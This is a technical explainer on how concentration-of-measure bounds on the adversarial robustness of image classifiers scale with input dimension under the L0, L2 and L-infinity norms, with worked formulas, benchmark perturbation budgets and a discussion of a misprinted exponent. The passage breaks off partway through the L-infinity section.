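# How concentration bounds on adversarial robustness scale with input dimension in the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms

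## What the bounds say and which perturbation budgets are to be judged

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, each with colleagues, first demonstrated such inputs in 2013. Many defences followed, and attackers broke most of them quickly. This led several groups in 2018 to ask whether a robust classifier can exist at all, using concentration of measure, a topic in high-dimensional geometry. Their theorems all show that when data spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space, every classifier has adversarial examples within some radius. Whether this matters in practice depends on how that radius compares with the size of the changes that benchmark tests allow.

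The theorems treat an image as a point in the pixel cube, which has one axis for each brightness value in the image, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The number of values is the input dimension, n. A greyscale pixel has one value and a colour pixel has three, one for each colour channel. So n is 784 for MNIST (handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels), 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels) and 150,528 for ImageNet (a much larger collection of colour photographs, at the usual 224 by 224 pixels).

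### Measuring a change

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) define a point x from class c as having an ε-adversarial example if the classifier gives a label other than c to some point within distance ε of x. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make.

"Distance" can mean several things. The L2 size of a change is its ordinary Euclidean length, its L-infinity size is the largest change to any single entry, and its L0 size is the number of entries that change at all, by whatever amount. Take an input with three entries and the change (0.3, 0.4, 0). Its L2 size is 0.5, its L-infinity size 0.4 and its L0 size 2. In a plane, the points within an L2 budget of x form a disc and those within an L-infinity budget form a square. An L0 budget of one entry gives a cross, the horizontal and the vertical line through x, running all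 the way to the edges. (For L0 the budget is a whole number, which the later sections write as k.)

### Expansion and isoperimetry

The ε-expansion of a set contains every point within distance ε of the set. In the L2 norm, expanding a disc of radius 1 by 0.1 gives a disc of radius 1.1. In L0, distance is the number of entries that differ. If the set is the lower left quarter of the unit square, allowing one entry to change expands it to every point that shares at least one coordinate with some point of the quarter. These points make up three quarters of the square, and allowing two entries to change expands the set to the whole square.

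An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower limit on how much any set of a given size grows when expanded. In the plane, a disc grows least among shapes of equal area. A disc of area 1 gains 0.39 in area when it expands by 0.1, a square of area 1 gains 0.43, and a strip measuring 4 by 0.25 gains 0.88. On the surface of a sphere, a hemisphere grows least among regions that cover half the surface.

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, expanding the northern hemisphere by 0.1 along the surface increases its share of the area from 50% to 55%. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, the same expansion increases it to at least 94.8%, according to the formula that Shafahi and colleagues use. This effect, where a small expansion of any set of non-negligible probability covers almost everything, is called concentration of measure. It happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to the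 equator, wherever the equator is drawn.

The cube is harder to handle than the sphere because the slowest-growing shape depends on the size of the set. This happens even in the unit square. When sets of area 0.5 are expanded by a distance of 0.1, a strip along one side grows to an area of 0.60 and a quarter disc in a corner to 0.63. When sets of area 0.01 are expanded by the same distance, the strip grows to 0.11 and the quarter disc to only 0.036. Shafahi and colleagues therefore use inequalities that bound the growth from below without identifying the slowest-growing shape.

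*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines the concentration function h(α, ε) as the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set can have, given that the set itself has probability at least α. For the unit square with uniform probability and L2 distance, the corner example shows that h(0.01, 0.1) is at most 0.036. Older texts fix α at one half and often report one minus this quantity.

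Some papers, including Shafahi and colleagues', also call a class "concentrated" when it occupies a tiny part of the cube. Their guarantee comes from concentration of measure, but this other property weakens it, so such classes are called "localised" from here on.

### A guarantee from volume

Shafahi and colleagues start from the share of the cube's volume that a classifier assigns to each class, assuming that it labels every point, including the vast majority that look like static. At most one class can take up more than half of the volume. For every other class c, the points not labeled c therefore make up at least half of the volume.

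Expanding that other region by ε leaves some volume uncovered, and the isoperimetric inequality puts an upper limit, s, on this volume. The uncovered points are the safe ones, since the classifier assigns the label c to them and to everything within ε of them. Any member of the class elsewhere is either already mislabeled or has an adversarial example.

The last step turns volume into probability. Let U, the density bound, be the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere, relative to the uniform density on the cube. A region of volume s can hold at most U × s of the class. The share of the class that the classifier mislabels or leaves open to attack is therefore at least

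1 − U × s.

The norm, the budget and the dimension all enter through s, and the data enter only through U.

The running example is a class spread uniformly over half of the cube. Its density is 2 there and 0 elsewhere, so U = 2 and the guarantee is 1 − 2s. Any class that occupies half of the cube or less has a U of at least 2, so none of them gets a stronger guarantee. If a formula of this kind guarantees nothing for the running example, it also guarantees nothing for a more localised class.

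For example, suppose the class consists of all images whose first entry is below 0.5, and the classifier is perfect. With an L2 or L-infinity budget of 0.1, the images whose first entry is between 0.4 and 0.5, which are 20% of the class, can cross the boundary. With an L0 budget of one entry, every image in the class can cross it.

This guarantee assumes no error rate, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. But the altered images in the example really do belong to the other class, and the classifier labels them correctly. The definition still counts them because it compares the new label with the original image's class, not the altered image's. Someone who cares about actual mistakes may reasonably find this definition too broad.

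A classifier that may answer "don't know" can also avoid the bounds. It could give real labels to only a very small part of the cube, and an attacker might then find no wrong label nearby. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region, which is harmless in some uses and a serious failure in others.

### A guarantee from errors

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) started instead from a classifier's mistakes. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. Among all sets of misclassified points of a given size on the inner sphere, a cap around a pole lies farthest, on average, from the rest of the sphere. In high dimensions, even a cap covering 1% of the area reaches almost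 to the equator, where nearly all the other points are.

Their approximation for the largest possible average distance to an error is Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and n is the input dimension. For an error rate of 1%, the numerator is 2.33, so the distance is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000.

Trained networks behaved much as the theory predicts. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

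*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extended the argument to any data distribution and any distance. A classifier's error region is the set of inputs it gets wrong. An attacker with budget ε can reach an error from exactly the inputs in the ε-expansion of that region. If the error rate is at least α, these inputs make up a share of at least h(α, ε).

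The proof that a small error region can grow to cover almost everything has two stages and needs only the concentration function for sets of probability one half. Suppose that expanding the error region by a budget b₁ left it covering less than half of the inputs. The inputs outside would then have probability above one half, so expanding them by b₁ would cover nearly everything. The original errors lie outside the expansion of these inputs, so the error rate could not exceed the probability left uncovered. If the error rate does exceed it, b₁ must be enough to reach half of the inputs. A second budget b₂ then expands the region from half of the inputs to nearly all of them.

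This guarantee requires the classifier to make some errors, but it assumes nothing about how much of the cube the classifier assigns to each class or how it classifies random noise. A perfect classifier has an empty error region, which stays empty when expanded. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a classifier, a simple network with quadratic units, on an unlimited stream of points. It separated the two spheres exactly and had no adversarial examples on them.

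The guarantee also defines an adversarial example differently, requiring the classifier to be wrong about the true label of the altered input itself. In the half-cube example with a perfect classifier, 20% of the class has an adversarial example at a budget of 0.1 under the earlier definition, and none of it does under this one. Some papers instead compare the classifier's output on the altered input with its output on the original. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody note that the definitions coincide in many natural settings, including image classification. This requires the true label to stay the same within the budget.

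### When a bound binds

A bound binds at a budget if it guarantees a positive share of vulnerable inputs there, and is vacuous otherwise. For the guarantee from errors, we count only the excess over α, the share that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. A bound can bind by guaranteeing that just 1% of a class is vulnerable, which would trouble few people. We therefore also use the 95% radius, the budget at which the bound guarantees that 95% of a class has a wrong label or an adversarial example.

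A vacuous bound is no evidence that a class is robust. The bound is a lower limit on the share of the class that can cross, so a negative value is compatible with any true share from none to all. In the running case, the simplified L2 formula (worked through in the next section) gives −1.99 at a budget of 0.1, yet 20% of the class can cross in the version of that case described above. A class may also be hard to defend for reasons these theorems leave out, for instance because images of two classes lie closer together than the budget.

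Even an exact concentration function would not establish how much robustness training can achieve. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues use it to study intrinsic robustness, the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with a given error rate could reach. They stress that an error region with a small expansion shows only that a robust classifier might exist, and that finding it by learning could be much harder or infeasible. On MNIST, for example, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that holds 1% of the digits and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them, but no trained model has this region as its error set. An ordinary convolutional network that they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of only 1.3.

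A bound that binds establishes that adversarial examples exist, but an attacker may still lack a practical way to find them.

### The budgets in use

L2 and L-infinity budgets have settled conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the standard leaderboard for robust image classifiers, with fixed budgets taken from earlier work. Researchers had chosen these budgets so that no allowed change should alter the true label, which is also the condition under which the definitions above agree. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still uses these values as reference points and adds an L2 budget for ImageNet. RobustBench has no leaderboard for MNIST, whose customary L-infinity budget of 0.3 comes from early work on adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images.

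Scionis and colleagues note that sparse attacks, which an L0 budget limits, have no comparable benchmark. The L0 budgets therefore come from papers on attacks and defences. These papers count changes in two ways. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) counts a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which presents a sparse attack, also count pixels. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker alter each channel separately and counts channel entries, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

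| Norm | Dataset | Budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | MNIST | 0.3 | convention, no leaderboard |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | Croce and colleagues |
| L-infinity | ImageNet | 4/255 (0.016) | Croce and colleagues |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Croce and colleagues |
| L2 | ImageNet | 3.0 | Scionis and colleagues |
| L0 | MNIST | 24, 50 or 100 entries (one per pixel) | Cinà and colleagues |
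| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 24, 50 or 100 entries | Cinà and colleagues |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 5, 10 or 20 pixels (up to 15, 30 or 60 entries) | *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* |
| L0 | ImageNet | 150 entries | Cinà and colleagues |
| L0 | ImageNet | 20, 50 or 100 pixels (up to 60, 150 or 300 entries) | *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* |
| L0 | ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes | 200 pixels (up to 600 entries) | Zhong and colleagues |

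Zhong and colleagues list 360 among the commonly used L0 budgets for CIFAR-10, but this is a training budget of 120 pixels counted in channel entries, three per pixel, and they test at 20 pixels.

The two ways of counting matter for the theory because the "pixels" in Shafahi and colleagues' L0 theorem are coordinates of the cube, and so channel entries. A guarantee for 20 changed entries also holds for an attacker who can change 20 pixels, since 20 entries lie in at most 20 pixels, but a guarantee for 60 entries may not hold for that attacker, because the entries might lie in 60 different pixels. We can also treat each colour pixel as a single unit, which gives a CIFAR-10 image 1,024 units. The L0 concentration result that Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody take from Michel Talagrand holds for any kind of unit, as long as the units vary independently.

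The sparse budgets are small as a share of the image, but they still allow damaging attacks. Twenty pixels are about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, yet by changing that many, the attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reduces accuracy to between 3.1% and 11.8% on nine CIFAR-10 models hardened against L2 or L-infinity attacks. A model trained against sparse attacks keeps 58.0% accuracy. Training evidently accounts for much of this difference, while the bounds concern the vulnerability that no training could remove.

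Any single budget is somewhat arbitrary. When Scionis and colleagues raised the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 above its reference value, 17 of their 20 defences changed rank by at least five places. A concentration bound gives a guaranteed share at every budget, so readers can apply it at the budgets they prefer.

The first step in judging a row of the table is to fix the norm, the dimension and the budget, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is to compute the bound for the running case and note the guaranteed share at the budget and the 95% radius. The third is to replace U = 2 with a value that fits real images, which fill far less of the cube. The fourth is to estimate the limit from image samples, without relying on a formula for the cube, and to check whether vulnerability changes with resolution as the theory predicts. If the guarantee is still positive after these corrections,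 the bound limits what any classifier covered by its assumptions can achieve at that budget.

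## Working out the L2 bound and how it scales with dimension

The guarantee 1 − U × s depends on s, the largest share of the space that an ε-expansion can leave uncovered. In the pixel cube, the L2 radius does not depend on n, and only the change per entry shrinks like 1/√n. Papers on these theorems often give the L2 radius as "of order 1/√n", which is correct on a sphere of radius 1. Applied to the pixel cube, that figure would wrongly imply that a vanishingly small L2 change must be enough to fool a classifier on a large image.

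### The sphere

The sphere is the easiest place to start because the shape that grows most slowly when expanded, the hemisphere, is simple. We only need to work out how much of the sphere an expanded hemisphere leaves uncovered. On a sphere of radius 1, expanding the southern hemisphere by ε leaves the cap north of latitude ε (in radians) uncovered.

The size of this cap depends on how quickly the sphere narrows towards the pole. The slice at latitude θ is a smaller sphere of radius cos θ, and its area is proportional to cos θ raised to the power n − 2. On an ordinary globe n is 3, so the power is 1, and the circle at latitude 0.1 (about 6 degrees) is 99.5% as long as the equator. In 500 dimensions the power is 498, and the slice at the same latitude has only 8% of the equator's area. The graph of slice area against latitude is a bell curve about 1/√n wide.

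Adding up the slices north of latitude ε leads to a formula that Shafahi and colleagues take from a book by Vitali Milman and Gideon Schechtman. The uncovered share is at most

√(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The constant √(π/8) is about 0.63. In 500 dimensions, with ε = 0.1, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.2% on the share of the sphere left uncovered. This is conservative, since the true share is nearer 1.3% by a normal approximation. The approximation comes from the proof by Gilmer and colleagues, which treats a single coordinate of a random point on the sphere as close to a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√n.

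For a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, this share takes the place of s, and the guarantee is

1 − U × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

For a class spread uniformly over half of the sphere, U is 2 and the guarantee reaches 95% at ε = 2.54/√(n − 1). Quadrupling n roughly halves this radius, which is 0.091 for n = 784, 0.046 for n = 3,072 and 0.0065 for n = 150,528.

These distances run along the surface. The straight-line (L2) distance between two points is shorter, so any point within a given distance along the surface is also within that distance in L2, and the guarantee also holds for L2.

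### From the Gaussian to the cube

No single shape grows slowest in the cube, so Shafahi and colleagues use a result about the Gaussian distribution. The n entries of a standard Gaussian vector are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(x) is the probability that an entry is below x, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.645) = 0.95.

For the Gaussian, the set of a given probability that grows least in L2 is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary). This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved in 1974 and Christer Borell proved independently soon after. Rotating the axes does not change the distribution, so we can assume the boundary is perpendicular to the first axis. The half-space then consists of all points whose first coordinate is below some number a, and its probability is Φ(a). Expanding it by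 ε moves the boundary to a + ε and raises the probability to Φ(a + ε). The other n − 1 coordinates can take any value before and after the expansion, so the formula does not contain n.

The next step maps Gaussian points into the cube by applying Φ to every coordinate. If z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, Φ(z) is its percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A random Gaussian vector therefore becomes a uniformly random point in the cube.

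This map also shrinks distances. For example, it sends 0 and 1 to about 0.50 and 0.84, and 1 and 2 to about 0.84 and 0.98. Φ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so it shrinks the gap between any two numbers by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.507. Applying Φ to every entry therefore shrinks the Euclidean distance between two points by at least the same factor, whether they have 784 entries or 150,528.

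Take any set A in the cube and write its volume as Φ(a). The Gaussian points that the map sends into A have total probability Φ(a). Expand this set of Gaussian points by √(2π)ε, and by the Gaussian inequality its probability rises to at least Φ(a + √(2π)ε). Everything in the expanded set was within √(2π)ε of a point that lands in A, so it lands within ε of A. The ε-expansion of A therefore has a volume of at least

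Φ(a + √(2π)ε).

If the labels other than c cover at least half of the cube, a is at least 0, and the uncovered volume s is at most Φ(−√(2π)ε). The guarantee for class c is

1 − U × Φ(−2.507ε).

(The same inequality holds in L-infinity, where it is far less useful, as the next section explains.)

### The running case

For a class spread uniformly over half of the cube, at least a fraction 1 − 2Φ(−2.507ε) of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε. This lower bound is 20% at ε = 0.1 and 79% at ε = 0.5, and it reaches 95% at ε = 0.78, where 2.507ε equals 1.96. These figures are the same for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because the formula does not depend on dimension.

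At the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0, the guarantee covers all but about one in 18 trillion members of the class in the running example. Real image classes have a much larger U, which later sections take into account.

An example shows where the vulnerability comes from. Let the class consist of all images with an average brightness below 0.5, which is half of the cube, and let the classifier be perfect. Nearly every image in the cube looks like static, and its average brightness is very close to 0.5 because it is an average of hundreds of independent entries. A single entry has a standard deviation of 0.289, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.289/√n, or about 0.010 for an MNIST-sized image (n = 784). About 95% of the class has an average brightness above 0.4798. An attacker who brightens every entry by 0.0202 pushes all of these images over the boundary (apart from a small correction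 for entries that are already almost white). The L2 size of this change is 0.0202 × √784, or 0.57.

For an ImageNet-sized image, brightening each entry by 0.00146 is enough, but there are 192 times as many entries, so the L2 size is again 0.57.

The brightness class also limits how much the theorem can be improved. The bound must hold for every class of this kind, and in this one the attacker needs a radius of 0.57 to reach 95% of the images. No valid proof could therefore lower the 95% radius for the running case from the current 0.78 to much below 0.57.

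The same gap appears in a purely geometrical study, *Dimension-free estimates on distances between subsets of volume ε*, in which Ismailov, Kanel-Belov and Ivlev (2023) asked how far apart two sets of equal volume can be in a cube of side 1. They let both sets expand until each fills half of the cube, at which point no distance remains between them. Their upper limit matches the one from the cube inequality above, and their lower limit is √(π/6), or about 0.72, times as large. For two sets that each fill 1% of a high-dimensional cube, the largest possible distance lies between 1.34 and 1.86, whereas two random points in an ImageNet-sized cube are typically 158 apart.

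Ismailov and colleagues found similar behaviour in other bodies of volume 1. In a ball, the largest distance between two sets that each fill 1% of the volume approaches 1.13 as n grows, even though the ball's radius increases roughly as √(n/(2πe)). The distance also stays bounded in simplexes, which generalise the triangle to n dimensions. As the sets get smaller, however, it increases faster in a simplex than in a ball, in proportion to the logarithm of the sets' volume rather than the square root of that logarithm.

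### What shrinks like 1/√n

The L2 bound shrinks with n on the unit sphere but not on the unit cube, because the cube gets larger as n grows. Every point of the sphere is at distance 1 from the centre for any n, while the cube's diagonal has length √n, which is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. A fixed distance of 0.78 is therefore a smaller fraction of the diagonal in higher dimensions.

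The standard Gaussian behaves like the cube. A typical vector has length about √n, and the 95% radius for a class that fills half of the distribution is 1.96 in every dimension. Dividing all entries by √n makes the typical length 1 and the radius 1.96/√n, much as on the sphere. The sphere's radius, 2.54/√(n − 1), is somewhat larger only because its formula gives a looser bound.

| Space | Size | 95% radius, n = 784 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
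|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | radius 1 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0.0065 |
| Gaussian, rescaled | typical length 1 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.0051 |
| Cube, rescaled | diagonal 1 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.0020 |
| Standard Gaussian | typical length √n | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Pixel cube | diagonal √n | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Mahloujifar and colleagues discuss this scaling in a remark in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Their general theorem applies to spaces rescaled so that the typical distance is about 1. They therefore set the cube's diagonal to 1, and the necessary perturbation is of order 1/√n. When distance is the number of changed entries, it can be as large as n, and the theorem gives a perturbation of order √n. In each case, the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the space is of order 1/√n.

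For images, distance in the rescaled cube is the root-mean-square change per entry, which is the L2 size divided by √n. For an MNIST image, it is 0.01 if every entry changes by 0.01, but also if one entry changes by 0.28 and the others stay the same, so a small value does not mean that every entry changes little. The 95% radius of 0.78 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.028 for MNIST, 0.014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for ImageNet. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, these are about 7, 3.6 and 0.5 levels.

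In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) rewrite the cube bound in terms of the mean squared error γ = ε²/n, the square of the root-mean-square change. The dimension then appears in the exponent, as exp(−πnγ), so for fixed γ and U the guarantee approaches 100% as n grows. In the running example, the guarantee for a root-mean-square change of 0.01 is 52% at the input size of MNIST, 84% at that of CIFAR-10 and practically 100% at that of ImageNet.

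The theorem predicts that larger images are much easier to attack if the change per entry stays fixed as n grows, but that n has no effect if the L2 budget stays fixed. The customary budgets are closer to a fixed change per entry. The L2 budget for ImageNet is six times that for CIFAR-10, but the root-mean-square changes are nearly equal, at 0.008 for ImageNet and 0.009 for CIFAR-10. Both predictions assume that U stays the same as n grows, which is not true for real images.

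Published radii are also easy to misread when the spaces differ in scale. Gilmer and colleagues' trained network had errors at an average distance of 0.18 on a sphere of radius 1, or 18% of the radius. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to its space, because a random point in a CIFAR-sized cube is typically 16 from the centre, and 0.5 is only 3% of that. For a fair comparison, both spaces need the same typical length. Enlarging the sphere for n = 3,072 to a radius of 16 raises its 95% radius from 0.046 to 0.73, close to the cube's 0.78.

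Some papers use L2 budgets that look large but are small per coordinate. Shafahi and colleagues, for example, illustrate L2 attacks with a budget of 10, about 13 times the 95% radius of the running case. On a 224 by 224 colour image, this is a root-mean-square change of only 0.026 per coordinate.

### A misprint in the cube theorem

Most papers quote the cube bound in a simplified form without Φ. The simplification uses a standard inequality for the tail of the normal distribution: for positive x, Φ(−x) is less than exp(−x²/2)/(√(2π)x). Putting in x = √(2π)ε gives the guarantee

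1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Shafahi and colleagues print the theorem with exp(−2πε²) instead of the exp(−πε²) given here. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof leads to exp(−πε²), and they treat the printed exponent as a typo. The error is in the last step of the proof, which uses the tail inequality for the curve exp(−t²), although the normal curve is exp(−t²/2). The exponent is correct elsewhere in Shafahi and colleagues' paper, including in the introduction. A project page at the University of Maryland has the correct exponent but puts 2π in the denominator where 2πε should be.

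For the running case, the four formulas give different answers:

| Formula for s | Guarantee at 0.1 | Guarantee at 0.5 | 95% radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(−√(2π)ε), not simplified | 20% | 79% | 0.78 |
| exp(−πε²)/(2πε), corrected | none (−2.08) | 71% | 0.81 |
| exp(−2πε²)/(2πε), as printed | none (−1.99) | 87% | 0.61 |
| exp(−πε²)/(2π), project page | 69% | 85% | 0.77 |

The −1.99 in the previous section comes from the printed formula, and the corrected value is −2.08. Both are negative only because the simplification is poor for small budgets. In the running case, the corrected simple formula gives no guarantee below a budget of about 0.26, whereas the formula with Φ gives a positive share at every budget above zero. The version with Φ is therefore the better one for checking whether the bound is vacuous at a small budget.

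The brightness class is a counterexample to the printed theorem. Under the printed formula, at most 7.7 parts in 100 million of the cube can be safe at a budget of 1.5. But in high dimensions, about 10 parts in 100 million of the cube consist of images so dark that no change of this size can raise their average to 0.5. The discrepancy has no practical importance at that budget, but it shows that the printed exponent is wrong. The version on the project page is more clearly wrong, because at a budget of zero, where the attacker can change nothing, it would guarantee that 68% of the running class is vulnerable even when the classifier is perfect.

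The misprint matters most at budgets around one half. It makes the 95% radius look about a fifth smaller than the proof supports, and it overstates the guarantee at the CIFAR-10 budget as 87% instead of 79%.

### Starting from a small error rate

So far the expansion has started from a region that covers half of the space. The guarantee from errors starts from the region that the classifier gets wrong, which is usually much smaller. The Gaussian inequality covers this case too. If the data follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the classifier has an error rate of α, then a budget of ε brings at least

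Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ)

of the inputs within reach of an error. Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on the normal scale with probability α below it, −2.33 for an error rate of 1% and 0 for 50%. The attack moves this point to the right by ε/σ.

For data spread uniformly over the whole cube, the inequality from the previous pages has the same form with σ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The table gives the L2 radius at which the formula guarantees that at least 50% or 95% of inputs are errors or lie within that distance of one.

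| Error rate without attack | Radius for 50% | Radius for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 1.58 |
| 0.1% | 1.23 | 1.89 |
| 1 in a million | 1.90 | 2.55 |

Starting from 1% instead of 50% adds 0.93 to the radius, the distance that the error region needs to grow to half of the cube. (The 95% radius in the first row is 0.66 and not 0.78 because it refers to 95% of the whole cube. The running case requires 95% of a class that fills half of it, which leaves only 2.5% of the cube uncovered.)

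At the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, an attack raises an error rate of 1% to at least 14%. The volume-based guarantee is 79% at the same budget, partly because it also counts altered images that truly belong to the other class. At the ImageNet budget of 3.0, the difference between the two guarantees hardly matters, because an error rate of 1% puts all but about one in ten million inputs within reach of an error.

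The radius grows slowly as the classifier improves. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, raises the 95% radius only from 1.58 to 2.55. Gilmer and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their spheres, where steadily increasing the distance to the nearest error requires drastically reducing the error rate.

Mahloujifar and colleagues' two-stage argument, which expands the errors first to half of the inputs and then to nearly all of them, gives the same distance here as the direct formula. On the normal scale, the distance is 2.33 from 1% to 50% and 1.64 from 50% to 95%, which add up to the formula's 3.97. The bound becomes looser when a simpler expression replaces Φ. For example, *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* states that a set with at least half of the Gaussian probability expands by r to cover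 at least 1 − ½exp(−r²/2). With this expression, the two stages require distances of 2.80 and 2.15, and the 95% radius in the cube rises from 1.58 to 1.97.

Real data vary more in some directions than in others. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends the Gaussian inequality to stretched distributions. In L2, σ becomes the standard deviation in the direction where the data vary most, and the slowest-growing set is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction. A classifier whose errors lie at the far end of that direction can therefore be much more robust than one would predict from the average spread of the data. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in most others, σ is 2, and every radius is 20 times what it would be if the standard deviation were 0.1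 in every direction.

MNIST is stretched in this way. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits by using a half-space at the end of a high-variance direction. They compared it with a half-space in a low-variance direction, which contains only 0.01% of the digits but has an average distance of just 0.084 from the dataset.

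## Working out the L-infinity bound

The cube inequality gives the same formula for the L-infinity and L2 norms, even though an L-infinity budget of ε lets the attacker change every entry of an image by up to ε, and an L2 budget of ε allows far fewer changes. The usual L-infinity budgets are small, so the formula gives a weak guarantee. For the running case at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it guarantees that 6.3% of the class is vulnerable. A classifier that uses only one entry is vulnerable on almost exactly that share of the class, so no better formula could raise the guarantee noticeably.

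### Comparing the two balls

The changes within an L2 budget of ε form a ball of radius ε, and those within an L-infinity budget of ε form a cube with sides of length 2ε. The cube's faces are at distance ε from its centre, so the ball fits inside and touches them. The corners, where every entry changes by the full ε, are at an L2 distance of √n × ε from the centre. This distance is 8.4 for MNIST at ε = 0.3, 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and 6.1 for ImageNet at ε = 4/255.

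Papers that test a defence in both norms often choose the L2 budget so that the two balls have equal volume. The cube has volume (2ε)ⁿ and a round ball of radius r has volume π^(n/2) × rⁿ/Γ(n/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Setting the two equal gives

r = (2ε/√π) × Γ(n/2 + 1)^(1/n).

By Stirling's formula, the n-th root of Γ(n/2 + 1) is close to √(n/(2e)) when n is large. The radius is therefore about √(2n/(πe)) × ε, or 0.484 × √n × ε, as *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) also derives.

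Many experiments use a rougher rule, r = √(n/π) × ε, which Eric Wong and colleagues gave in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) and described as an overapproximation within a constant factor. Mahloujifar and colleagues adopted it for their L2 experiments. The rule makes the radius about 17% too large. Because volume grows with the n-th power of the radius, this makes the ball's volume more than 10²⁰⁰ times too large for a CIFAR-sized input.

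| Dataset and budget | L2 length at the corners | L2 length of a random allowed change | Radius of equal volume | Radius by the rough rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4 | 4.85 | 4.09 | 4.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.51 | 2.95 | 3.43 |

Wong and colleagues convert an L-infinity budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 to an L2 budget of 36/255. This figure fits n = 1,024, the number of pixels, whereas using all 3,072 channel entries would give 63/255. Anyone who reuses 36/255 as the L2 equivalent of 2/255 is therefore using a smaller budget than the rule prescribes.

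Even when an L-infinity ball and an L2 ball have equal volume, they barely overlap in high dimensions. If each entry changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the average squared change per entry is ε²/3, so the L2 length of the whole change is about √(n/3) × ε, or 0.577 × √n × ε. This is 19% more than the radius of the L2 ball, and in high dimensions very few random changes are short enough to fall inside it. For a CIFAR-sized input, the overlap is less than 10⁻²⁵ of either ball's volume. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* proves that the overlap vanishes as n grows, and *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds bounds on it for typical image datasets. Both papers conclude that full protection against L-infinity attacks need not give any protection against L2 attacks.

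Equal volume is also a poor guide to how much damage an attacker can do. According to *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, the two closest digits in MNIST are about 3.24 apart in L2. An L2 attacker with the equal-volume radius of 4.09 could therefore turn some digits into other digits from the dataset. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 could do this only if no pixel differed by more than 0.3 between the two digits.

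### The bound and the one-entry classifier

The L-infinity size of a change is never greater than its L2 size, so every point within L2 distance ε of a set is also within L-infinity distance ε. The L-infinity expansion of a set therefore contains its L2 expansion, and the lower limit on growth from the previous section carries over unchanged. The same argument works for every norm Lp with p of at least 2, and Shafahi and colleagues accordingly state a single inequality for all of them. In L-infinity, too, the guarantee is

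1 − U × Φ(−2.507ε).

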